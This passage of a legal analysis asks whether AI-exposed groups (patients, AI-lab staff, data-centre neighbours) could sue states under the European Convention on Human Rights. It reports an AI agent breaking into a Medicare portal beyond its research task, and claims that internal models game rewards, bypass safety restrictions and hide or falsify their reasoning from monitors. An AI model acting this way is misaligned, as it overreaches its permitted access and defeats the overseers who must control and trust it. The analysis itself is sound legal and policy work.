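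On 5 December the FBI added that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, but it did not identify the groups responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The United States is not a party to the Convention, so in Strasbourg the FBI's warnings would matter only as information available to European governments.

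None of these warnings identifies a particular hospital as the next target, so they are probably too general to trigger the *Osman* duty, as the earlier hostage-takings were in the Moscow theatre case. The claimant would have a much stronger case if officials had warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in software her hospital used, and the health ministry knew that the hospital had not fixed it. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency had issued warnings of this kind since January 2020 about the flaw that attackers later used to enter the Düsseldorf hospital's network.

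But a patient would struggle to learn about an unrepaired flaw. Hospitals have good reason to keep security audits secret, because publishing them would help attackers. She might know only that her hospital had suffered previous failures or that a public auditor had criticised the health service in general. A court could examine the full audit confidentially, but she would first need enough evidence to persuade it to request the audit.

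### An agent that nobody told to attack

People chose to carry out the attacks that the NCSC and FBI described, even when AI did most of the work. But on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although its task was only to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

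The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The company found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

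OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Agency staff noticed the email the next day. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach unacceptable, and three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

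The breach is weak evidence of a threat to life because no patient's treatment depended on the statistics portal. But it makes one part of the loss-of-control scenario less speculative, because an agent with an ordinary research task entered a government health system without anyone asking it to. A claimant would still have to explain why an agent might disable a hospital rather than read its files.

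The incident involved no human attacker whom the police could have stopped, so a claimant would rely on the state's duty to regulate dangerous activities rather than on *Osman*. If she succeeded, the state would have a duty to regulate the developer directly, whereas a complaint about criminals using ARTEX mainly concerns the hospital's defences.

### Would the claim reach AI developers?

A government could object that the dialysis patient's complaint is about hospital security rather than AI. Criminals attacked Synnovis and the Düsseldorf hospital with no known help from AI, and her hospital would need working backups even if language models didn't exist.

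The NCSC's findings support this objection. Martin reports that the agency said attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This helps the patient show that the state had reasonable measures available, but it makes it harder to argue that those measures must include restrictions on AI developers, because a state that secured its hospitals well might meet its duty without regulating AI.

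Regulating the leading developers might also come too late for the tools already in use. ARTEX is open source, so anyone can copy and change it. Its developer removed the original in October 2026, but copies still circulate, according to JC Post. The NCSC found that attackers were combining such programs with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Governments could require companies to check their customers and stop the reselling, but they cannot recall open models people have already downloaded.

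In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences. *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (CBS News, 2026) describes the letter as a warning that the developers' own technology may soon be used in sophisticated attacks on institutions, including hospitals. The letter had more than 100 other signatories, according to *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026).

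In their letter, the companies asked for more government investment and cooperation to protect hospitals and water systems. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen replied that a threat serious enough to demand urgent government action also justifies binding rules for the companies that create it. The group also accused the companies of lobbying against such rules. As a legal argument, this is incomplete, because a state could accept that the companies helped create the danger and still decide that better hospital security is the most effective response. The letter is more useful as evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

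For her claim to cover AI development, the claimant would have to show that hospitals cannot improve their defences quickly enough. She has some evidence for this. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) says that progress in the most advanced AI models changes the risk for every organisation. Hospitals often keep equipment for many years and may be unable to replace it before attackers have better models.

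If she could prove that, security improvements alone would not be adequate, and the state would have to consider measures aimed at developers, such as testing models for hacking ability before release. She would need expert evidence that a specific measure would reduce the danger to hospitals like hers. The main evidence against her would be the NCSC's view that nearly all the attacks it has seen were preventable.

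### What a court could order

The patient would first have to go to the national courts, which may be the best place for her claim. Depending on the country, a judge might order a hospital or health ministry to assess the danger, fix a known weakness by a set date, or plan how to continue her treatment during an attack. A useful plan would include backups that staff have tested and an agreement with a dialysis unit that uses different suppliers.

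The Strasbourg Court is less likely to be so specific. It normally declares that a state has violated the Convention, may award compensation, and leaves the state to choose how to prevent further violations. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments, then supervises the state's response. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court declined to prescribe particular climate measures, and it would probably be just as reluctant to decide which software a hospital should replace.

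If an attack had already closed her dialysis unit and nobody had arranged other treatment, she could request an interim measure. The danger would then be imminent and personal, and the Court could tell the state to ensure that she received dialysis elsewhere. Such an order could save her life, but it would not prevent another attack.

An order to stop a company from training or releasing a model is much less likely, because the state could protect her while interfering less with other people's rights and ordinary uses of AI. Requiring developers to report incidents would be more realistic. If an AI agent entered a hospital's network, an 83-day delay in reporting it could leave staff unaware of a weakness that criminals might also find. A reporting rule would let her claim cover AI companies without requiring a judge to decide how dangerous their models are.

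A government could also end the case by giving her what she needs. If her hospital repaired its systems and arranged reliable alternative treatment while the case was pending, the Court could treat the matter as resolved and remove the case from its list without deciding whether the state must regulate AI.

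## Workers at AI laboratories

An employee of an AI laboratory works close to the models that worry AI safety campaigners, but she is about as likely as any member of the public to die in an AI catastrophe, a relative exposure of about 1. An AI system that escaped human control would act through computer networks and could harm people on another continent as easily as the engineers who trained it, whereas a factory explosion kills the people in the factory first. An engineered disease would be no more likely to start at the laboratory whose model had helped the attackers than anywhere else.

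Workers at AI laboratories face some danger from people who want to attack AI companies. They may also have evidence about catastrophic risks that is unavailable to outsiders.

### Attacks on AI companies

Police say a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. The man then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down. ABC7 News' *TX man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, witnesses saw him trying to hit the building's glass with a chair. It also reports that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days later.

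1News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO home charged with attempted murder* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the man with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard. He had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to court documents cited in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The city's district attorney said the attack posed an extreme danger to the company's workers and the people around Altman, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

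Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that, in the next ten years, an attacker kills one of an AI company's 5,000 employees, in a country of 50 million people. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the attacker threatens nobody else. The ten-year risk of death from such an attack is then:

- employee: 0.02 ÷ 5,000 = 0.000004, or 1 in 250,000
- average resident: 0.02 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0000000004, or 1 in 2.5 billion

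The employee's relative exposure is 10,000, ten times that of the dialysis patient in the cyberattack example. But her absolute exposure is 1 in 250,000, which is 500 times lower than the patient's, and a court is unlikely to call that risk real and immediate without evidence of a specific threat.

An employee with such evidence would not have to wait until someone injured her to complain. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 2 cites *Makuchyan and Minasyan v Azerbaijan and Hungary* (2020), in which a man threatened to kill one of the applicants while trying to break down his door with an axe. The Court examined that applicant's complaint even though the attacker never reached him. An employee would be in a similar position if she were inside an office that an attacker was trying to break into and set on fire. If the police had known about the threat and done nothing, she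 could rely on the *Osman* duty.

The attacks on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters happened in the United States, which is not a party to the Convention. Staff at a laboratory in London or Paris would have to show that someone was threatening them there. If they did, the state would have to protect them from that person, but it would not have to regulate the models they were building.

### Asbestos, diving and rocket fuel

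To challenge the state's failure to regulate AI, the employee would have to argue that AI development is itself a hazard to the people who work on it. The Court's cases about dangerous workplaces show what that argument would involve.

In *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the applicants were 18 former workers at a state-owned shipyard and the family of another, Mr Attard. The men had repaired ships insulated with asbestos, and breaking it apart released fibres into the air. Attard died at 61 of mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos. All but one of the surviving workers had breathing problems and plaques in their lungs.

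The Court found a violation of Article 2, the right to life, only in Attard's case. It held that Article 2 did not apply to the others because their conditions were not life-threatening and would not inevitably lead to cancer. It examined their complaints under Article 8, which protects private and family life and requires the state to take largely the same practical measures against dangerous activities as Article 2 does. It found that Malta had violated the Article 8 rights of all 18. One of them, Francis Dyer, had no sign of asbestos disease, but the Court still awarded him €1,000. Most of the others received €9,000.

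Of these applicants, Dyer comes closest to making a claim before any harm. But he had spent his career in a shipyard where workers breathed asbestos, and the Court did not separately explain why he qualified without having the disease. An AI employee has had no comparable exposure to something that damages the body.

The applicants in *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013) were seven former North Sea divers with lasting disabilities. A diver who returns too quickly from high pressure can develop decompression sickness, so diving companies used tables that set how slowly to bring him back. Faster tables saved time and helped companies win contracts, and the companies kept them secret from competitors. In 1984 Norway's Petroleum Directorate found that the fastest and slowest tables for a 1,000-foot dive differed by almost a week. The fastest was quicker than a table other companies reserved for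 serious emergencies.

The authorities did not pass these concerns on to the divers. The Court accepted that Norway had otherwise made considerable efforts to protect them, but held that it had violated Article 8 by not making the companies disclose their tables and not telling the divers how the tables differed. The Court did not rule on Article 2 because it regarded the main problem as long-term damage to health rather than sudden death.

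*Mučibabić v. Serbia* (2016) concerned an explosion in June 1995 at a Belgrade factory that was secretly making rocket fuel for the State Intelligence Service. Eleven people died, including the applicant's son, and ten were seriously injured. Neither company involved had a licence to make the fuel. An expert later criticised how many people were present without knowing what they were making.

The case is weaker authority on workplace safety than these facts suggest. Serbia did not ratify the Convention until 2004, so the Court had no jurisdiction over the safety failings of 1995. It found a violation only because the criminal proceedings were still unfinished more than twenty years after the explosion. ECHRCaseLaw's *Significant delays in the investigations into the death of 26* summarises the Court's judgment on a 2008 explosion at an Albanian weapons-dismantling site. That judgment also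 concerned the investigation and trial. An applicant can bring that kind of complaint only after someone has died or survived a life-threatening incident.

### Is an AI laboratory like these workplaces?

In all three workplaces, the danger fell mainly on the workers, the authorities knew or should have known about it, and at least some workers lacked information they needed. An employee of an AI laboratory could probably prove that the state knew of a danger, and might also prove that she lacked information. But she could not show that a catastrophe would fall mainly on her and her colleagues.

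In *Brincat*, Malta argued that the international asbestos convention dated only from 1986 and that Malta had never ratified it. The European Court of Human Rights held that the government should still have known of the danger by the early 1970s, because the applicants had listed hundreds of earlier publications, many in British medical journals that Malta's senior medical officials could have read. The Court also observed that economic interests had made governments slow to acknowledge the harm. A government therefore could not excuse its ignorance of AI risk by saying that no treaty existed yet. It could reply that asbestos had already made people ill, while the literature on losing control of AI consists largely of experiments and forecasts.

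Whether an employee lacks information depends on her job. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities may know far more than any official, while a recruiter or software contractor at the same company may never see the results. If the state lets the company treat those results as business secrets, the contractor's position is similar in some ways to that of the Norwegian divers.

A contractor at an AI laboratory who read an alarming test report could resign, but a catastrophe would be just as likely to kill her afterwards. By contrast, a diver who saw that his employer used an unusually fast decompression table could avoid the danger by refusing the job.

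*Vilnes* might therefore be more useful to people outside the laboratory. The Court held that the right to information covers risks that have not yet materialised, and that uncertainty about the long-term effects of diving called for "a very cautious approach". A member of the public could cite this reasoning to demand that developers publish their safety tests, a more modest request than an end to AI development. But *ECtHR extends its case law on the right to information* (Verdonck, 2014) explains that the right grew out of cases about individuals exposed to health risks from polluting industries. The applicant would still have to show a personal connection to the risk.

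Norway limited the effect of the judgment further. Under its Government's *Redress for former divers and survivors*, divers outside the original case could claim compensation if they had suffered "actual injury" because of the missing information. An uninjured AI employee who won a similar ruling might get better disclosure, but probably little money.

### Staff who chose the job and can leave

A government would point out that AI researchers chose their work and that many are very well paid. Norway similarly argued that the divers had entered the industry "of their own volition" and for considerable sums. The European Court of Human Rights did not accept this as a complete defence. It started from the Norwegian Supreme Court's view that diving is risky, but that divers could not have accepted the risk of after-effects nobody had told them about. The Court focused on whether the divers had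 enough information to give informed consent.

Malta argued that anyone working in a shipyard would know the hazards. The Court replied that this contradicted the government's claim to have been unaware of them for years. Malta also said that workers had received an allowance for handling asbestos, but it gave no evidence that any of the applicants had been offered one. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether extra pay can make up for a known danger.

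These answers help an employee who was not told about the risks more than one who knew them. In *Vilnes*, three of the men also complained about test dives, which companies used to find out whether people could work at greater depths. The Court rejected that complaint, partly because the men had received information beforehand and medical and ethical bodies had approved the dives. A researcher whose job is to test dangerous models, and who has read the results, would resemble a test diver more than a diver who did not know which decompression table was safe.

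The objection that employees accepted the risk in return for their salaries is weaker when the risk is a catastrophe. Resigning would protect an employee from an arsonist at the office, but not from an AI system that nobody could control. Because she would face that risk whether or not she worked at the laboratory, she cannot have accepted it in return for her salary, and her employment does not strengthen her claim to be a victim.

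### What employees know about unreleased models

Outsiders have often lost cases about future dangers because they had little evidence beyond general reports. Employees may have seen the test results, internal warnings and incident records that those cases lacked.

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

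The sources described two ways the usual safeguards can fail. As models become more capable, they get better at the reward gaming that Christiano described, and may bypass safety restrictions to score higher. Researchers also rely on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but some of the most advanced internal models have reportedly hidden that reasoning or produced a misleading version of it. If so, a monitor could read an innocent explanation while the model was doing something else.

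OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Employees at both companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use, but Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills notes that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

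### Legal protection for employees who speak

An employee who reveals such information could lose her job or face a lawsuit for breach of confidence. Whether the law protects her depends on where she works, what she reveals and whom she tells.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has forbidden developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to prove that a disaster will follow. Employees can also report violations of the Act, and large developers must provide an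 anonymous internal channel for reports.

SB 53's protections have two gaps. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who came across an alarming result might not qualify. They also apply only to reports made to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people within the company who have authority over the employee or can investigate the problem. An employee who speaks to a journalist or a dialysis patient's lawyer does not get the same protection.

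Federal whistleblower protection in the United States comes from separate laws on particular subjects, such as securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to federal authorities or within their company. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the congressional term ends in January 2027.

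The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. Contractors and former employees can qualify for protection, as well as current staff. They can report internally or to the authorities, but the directive protects public disclosures only in narrower circumstances, such as an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A company could also do something dangerous without violating the Act. The United Kingdom's whistleblowing law is broader in this respect, because it covers disclosures that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no AI rule has been broken.

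Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, can protect whistleblowers in private companies. In *Heinisch v Germany* (2011), the Court ruled in favour of a nurse who had lost her job after filing a criminal complaint about staff shortages in a care home for the elderly. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), it ruled in favour of an employee of an accounting firm who had received a criminal fine for giving clients' tax documents to a journalist. The Court considers whether the person acted in good faith and could have reported the matter through another channel, how reliable and important the information was, how much harm the disclosure caused, and how severe the punishment was.

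An AI employee would have a stronger case for revealing that her company had hidden a failed safety test than for publishing instructions that would let others misuse the model. If she lost her job in Europe for a justified disclosure and the national courts failed to protect her, she could easily show that she was a victim, because the violation would already have happened to her personally. But it would concern her right to speak, so the Court could rule in her favour without deciding whether the state had done enough about the danger.

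### Could an employee's evidence support someone else's claim?

An employee's evidence would be most useful for proving that a danger exists. In the collider case, the complainant lost because she could not explain coherently how the catastrophe would happen. An AI researcher could describe what a model did in a test, which safeguard failed, and why that failure might be dangerous outside the laboratory. Other experts could then check the account against the company's records.

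The Axios report could not do this on its own, because its sources are anonymous and a court could not question them or see the tests they describe. An employee's opinion that a model is unsafe is also weaker evidence than a record of how the model behaved. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", but this is a prediction about future models, and a government would answer it with predictions from other experts.

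The report may be better evidence of what governments have reason to know. After more than two dozen sources raised such concerns, a government that never asked the companies for their test results would find it hard to say that it had investigated the risk properly. In Germany, a claimant could use that failure to challenge the government's assessment of the danger. But if the government did ask, the companies' replies would also be evidence, and it might reasonably conclude that the safeguards they described were enough for now.

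Even conclusive evidence that a model was dangerous would not give an ordinary member of the public a personal connection to the risk. But if an employee testified that an unreleased model had repeatedly broken into the kind of software the dialysis patient's hospital uses, the patient could connect that model to a threat to her own life. She could also answer the objection that her complaint is really about hospital security.

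She would do best to obtain this evidence early, in the national courts, which may be able to order a witness to appear or a company to produce its records. The Strasbourg Court seldom hears witnesses. In *Vilnes* it said it would be cautious about replacing the national courts' careful findings of fact with its own, so a claimant who failed to prove the danger in the national courts would struggle to prove it in Strasbourg.

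## Residents near data centres

Someone who lives beside a data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run AI models, might fear pollution from its power supply, an attack on the building, or the models themselves. She is more exposed than other people to the pollution and to an attack, but no more exposed to anything the models might do. She may therefore have a good claim about the pollution or the risk of an attack, but no stronger complaint than anyone else about catastrophic AI risk.

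### The gas turbines in Southaven

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX, burns natural gas in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus data centres around Memphis. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed at least 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without the permits that the federal Clean Air Act requires, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

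The NAACP says the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A later Tom's Hardware article, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, reports alleged emissions of more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are one side's allegations, not measurements. For comparison, the health department in Shelby County, Tennessee, gave xAI a permit in July 2025 for 15 turbines at its first Memphis data centre that limited nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year.

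xAI denies that it has harmed the air. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), a blog's account of a brief the company filed in October, lists its main arguments. Mississippi's environmental regulator approved the turbines in writing, the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, and the turbines are temporary. The number had nevertheless grown from 18 in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in the same account. In March 2026 the state approved permits for permanent turbines at the site.

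In June 2026 the US Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to end the case, arguing that it threatened national security. Judge Debra Brown ruled in October that the government could join the lawsuit but could not end it, according to *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026). Four days later, the government filed a complaint asking her to declare that the case could not continue over its objection (*U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

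On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. The regulator had treated the turbines as exempt because they sat on trailers and so counted as mobile. Brown held that this view did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Ireland (2026) reports in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* that the court also found that the NAACP has statutory standing, meaning that Congress has given people in its position a right to bring this kind of case. Hunt, who sued OpenAI in Hawaii, could not point to any such statute. A plaintiff in a federal court also needs an injury of her own, which is much harder to describe for a person who fears superintelligence than for one who breathes turbine exhaust. Brown wrote that such plaintiffs "seek penalties that redress harm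 to themselves" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

Other neighbours are suing over noise. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a proposed class action by residents who say a data centre's power plant has reduced their quality of life and the value of their homes. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of the claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

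### The same plant in Europe

If a similar plant stood beside a European town, its neighbours could complain to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. They would probably rely on Article 8, which covers the home, rather than Article 2, the right to life. Pearson (2025) explains in *A matter of life and breath for Ella* that most successful environmental complaints have used Article 8 because the Court demands so much proof of danger under Article 2.

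In *Fadeyeva v Russia* (2005), the applicant lived about 450 metres from a huge steel plant, inside a buffer zone where Russian law did not allow people to live. She won under Article 8 because the state had neither moved her nor reduced the pollution to a safe level. Noise can also violate Article 8, as it did in *Moreno Gómez v Spain* (2004), where the authorities had officially acknowledged the disturbance at night. Data centres can use a lot of water for cooling. The Court accepted in *Hudorovič and Others v Slovenia* (2020) that a long-standing lack of safe drinking water could engage Article 8, but a neighbour would need to show more than a drop in the reservoir's water level.

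Pearson thinks Article 2 should now also cover severe air pollution, at least in the United Kingdom. Ella Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with asthma, died in London in 2013, and a coroner later found that air pollution had contributed to her death. He named traffic as the main source of her exposure and told three government departments that delay in reducing pollution was causing avoidable deaths. Pearson argues that the state could not say it was unaware of the risk after that. His argument is persuasive about what the state knew, but it is less helpful to a data centre's neighbour who must separate the exhaust of one power plant from that of every car and factory in the area.

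The Court reduced that problem in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy*, decided on 30 January 2025. For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in the provinces of Naples and Caserta, an area Italians call the Terra dei Fuochi (land of fires). The authorities had known since at least the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates. In 2011 the US Navy took precautions to protect its staff living there. Italy did not begin to map the contaminated land systematically until 2013.

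The Court found that Italy had violated Article 2, without requiring the residents to prove that a particular pollutant had made them ill. It accepted that the risk to their lives was imminent because they had lived for years with continuous pollution that they could not avoid. Italy objected that there was no scientific proof of what the waste had done to each applicant. The Court replied that the state had a duty to investigate those effects, and could not use its failure to do so as proof that it had no duty.

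A claimant worried about AI could use this last argument against a government that had never studied the danger. But the Court relied on the fact that the general risk from the waste had long been known, and nobody disputed that dioxins and heavy metals can kill.

### Who was on the wrong side of the line

Italian ministers had drawn up a list of 90 municipalities that the waste had affected. Almost 3 million people live there, 52 per cent of the population of Campania, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court. The size of the group did not prevent its members from being victims. Unlike other Italians, they lived in the affected municipalities, and their relative exposure was above 1.

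The Court rejected nine individual applicants' complaints as inadmissible because they, or the relatives on whose behalf they complained, had not lived in any of the 90 listed municipalities. Some of their towns bordered listed ones, and a few were surrounded by them. The applicants argued that smoke and contaminated water do not stop at a municipal boundary, and an Italian Senate committee had said that the list rested on presumptions. The Court acknowledged these points but thought the authorities were better placed to define the affected area, and it did not have enough evidence that the pollution had reached these applicants' homes.

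Two others had moved away from the affected towns. The Court considered that the situation had ended for them when they left, which started the six-month time limit then in force for complaints. Five local associations also failed, because an association has no life or health of its own and their members could have applied themselves.

These refusals matter for a data centre's neighbours because no ministry is likely to have published a list of the streets affected by the centre's turbines. An applicant would need her own evidence, such as readings from an air monitor near her home or a model of where the wind carries the exhaust. If the authorities had mapped an affected zone and her house lay just outside it, she would need very good evidence.

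The state would probably also argue that the facts of *Cannavacciuolo* were different. The dumping in Campania was illegal and unregulated and had gone on for decades, while a data centre's turbines might have run for a year under an official permit. If the surrounding air met the legal standards, as xAI says it does around Memphis, the Court would probably let the national authorities decide how to balance electricity against clean air. Her case would be much stronger if the state had let a company run a plant without the permit that national law required.

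### The models inside the building

If a resident won a case over nitrogen oxide emissions from a nearby data centre, that would not make her a victim of catastrophic AI risk, even if the data centre were running the most dangerous model in the world.

People who live near a data centre, like employees of an AI laboratory, are no closer than anyone else to where an engineered outbreak, a cyberattack or an escaped AI system would do damage. An AI model is a very large file of numbers that a company can copy to several places and people can use over the internet.

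The Southaven plant shows that exposure to AI models has little to do with living near the facilities that run them. In its October brief, xAI said the facilities there run its own model, Grok, and also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that a sudden loss of power would affect "hundreds of millions of customers and users".

People living next to a nuclear power station will usually be exposed to more radioactive material in an accident than people farther away, because the material is on the site. A data centre contains nothing comparable. Its batteries might catch fire and endanger the neighbours first, but that would be a local accident regardless of what the computers were running.

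She might try to put everything into a single complaint about "the dangers of the data centre". Some invented numbers show why that would not help. Suppose that over ten years the pollution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a neighbour and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the average resident of the country, and that an AI catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing anyone at all. The risks of death are then approximately:

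- neighbour: 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011
- average resident: 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101

Her relative exposure to the pollution is 10. Her relative exposure to both dangers together is 0.0011 ÷ 0.00101, or about 1.09. The more dangerous AI is, the closer the combined figure comes to 1, so adding the catastrophe to her complaint hides the high exposure to pollution that made her a victim. A court would in any case consider the two complaints separately and examine her connection to each.

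The remedies also differ, because filters, quieter equipment or a connection to the electricity grid could end the pollution without changing how the model runs.

A pollution lawsuit could slow an AI company down. xAI told the appeal court that if the judge granted the injunction the NAACP wants, Grok "would effectively cease to function" and the companies would lose billions of dollars. A campaigner concerned mainly with AI risk might reasonably support the lawsuit for that reason. But xAI has a strong incentive to exaggerate the effect of an order it opposes, and it could look for computing power elsewhere. Even if the judge granted the injunction, the ruling would not address whether the models are dangerous.

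### An attack on the building

If someone bombs a data centre, people living nearby are in more danger than people in the next county. This is the only way the race to build advanced AI could threaten local residents in particular.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state close to building an overwhelmingly powerful AI would put its rivals' survival at risk, either by using the system against them or by losing control of it. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project. They might begin by spying on it or secretly corrupting a training run, then use more open cyberattacks,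 and finally bomb the data centres. The paper argues that if every state knew this would happen, none would try to race ahead.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a government may not know how close a rival is to a dangerous system, or whether destroying one building would stop the work. It might attack too early, or destroy a data centre that did not matter. Deterrence that depends on such guesses could make an attack more likely.

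Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large AI data centres in remote places, as governments did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city. A claimant could quote that advice against a state that had approved a huge data centre on the edge of a town.

Data centres have already been attacked in war. Amazon said that in March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. These buildings provided general computing services. The strikes show that a state or its allies may treat a data centre as a target, but they are not evidence that anyone has yet bombed one to stop an AI project.

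The US government has made xAI's site in Southaven look more like a military one. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, reports a statement that a Defense Department official filed to help xAI get the NAACP's lawsuit dismissed. The official said that US forces had used Grok to help deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of fighting in Iran, and that closing the power plant would impair the military's ability to keep pace with its adversaries. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The statement gives neighbours very strong evidence that the site meets the first condition.

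Nobody has publicly threatened to attack the Southaven plant. Its neighbours are many times more exposed to an attack than people elsewhere in the United States, but their absolute exposure is tiny if the chance of an attack is tiny. People who lived near missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear reactors have brought cases in European courts over very similar fears.

### Missiles and chemical weapons in Germany

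In 1983 the West German government allowed the United States to station new nuclear missiles in the country. Several people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that this endangered their lives, because the Soviet Union might strike first to destroy the missiles. The court rejected their complaints as inadmissible that December (BVerfGE 66, 39). It reasoned that a Soviet attack would be the decision of a foreign state, for which German authorities were not responsible. It also held that judges had no legal standard for deciding whether the missiles made an attack more or less likely, and that this assessment was up to the government.

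This precedent is the least favourable to someone who fears an attack on a data centre, because she fears the same kind of threat. Her own state permits a facility, and a hostile state might then decide to destroy it. A German court could give her the same answer, that judging the intentions of foreign powers is the government's job.

The missile decision was partly useful to later claimants. In the collider case, the BVerfG cited it as authority for the fairly generous principle that early signs of a serious danger to many people can be enough to require protection. The court also cited it for the point that judges should not replace a responsible expert assessment with their own, which was the deference that had decided the 1983 complainants' case.

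Four years later the court considered the chemical weapons that the United States stored in West Germany (BVerfGE 77, 170). People who lived near suspected depots feared both an accident and an attack. Their complaints also failed, partly as inadmissible and partly on the merits. The court held that the state has wide discretion in how it protects life. It later relied on this decision when it demanded a coherent explanation from the collider's opponent.

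Chemical weapons can leak without an attack, so the depots' neighbours could point to a hazard on the site itself. A data centre's neighbour who fears bombs can point only to an enemy, which puts her closer to the complainants of 1983. Her case is stronger than theirs in one respect, because drones had hit data centres by 2026, whereas nobody had ever fired a nuclear weapon at a missile base. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected the Dutch petitions about nuclear weapons, which suggests that it would also reject hers unless there were signs of an imminent attack on her area.

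### Swiss nuclear power stations

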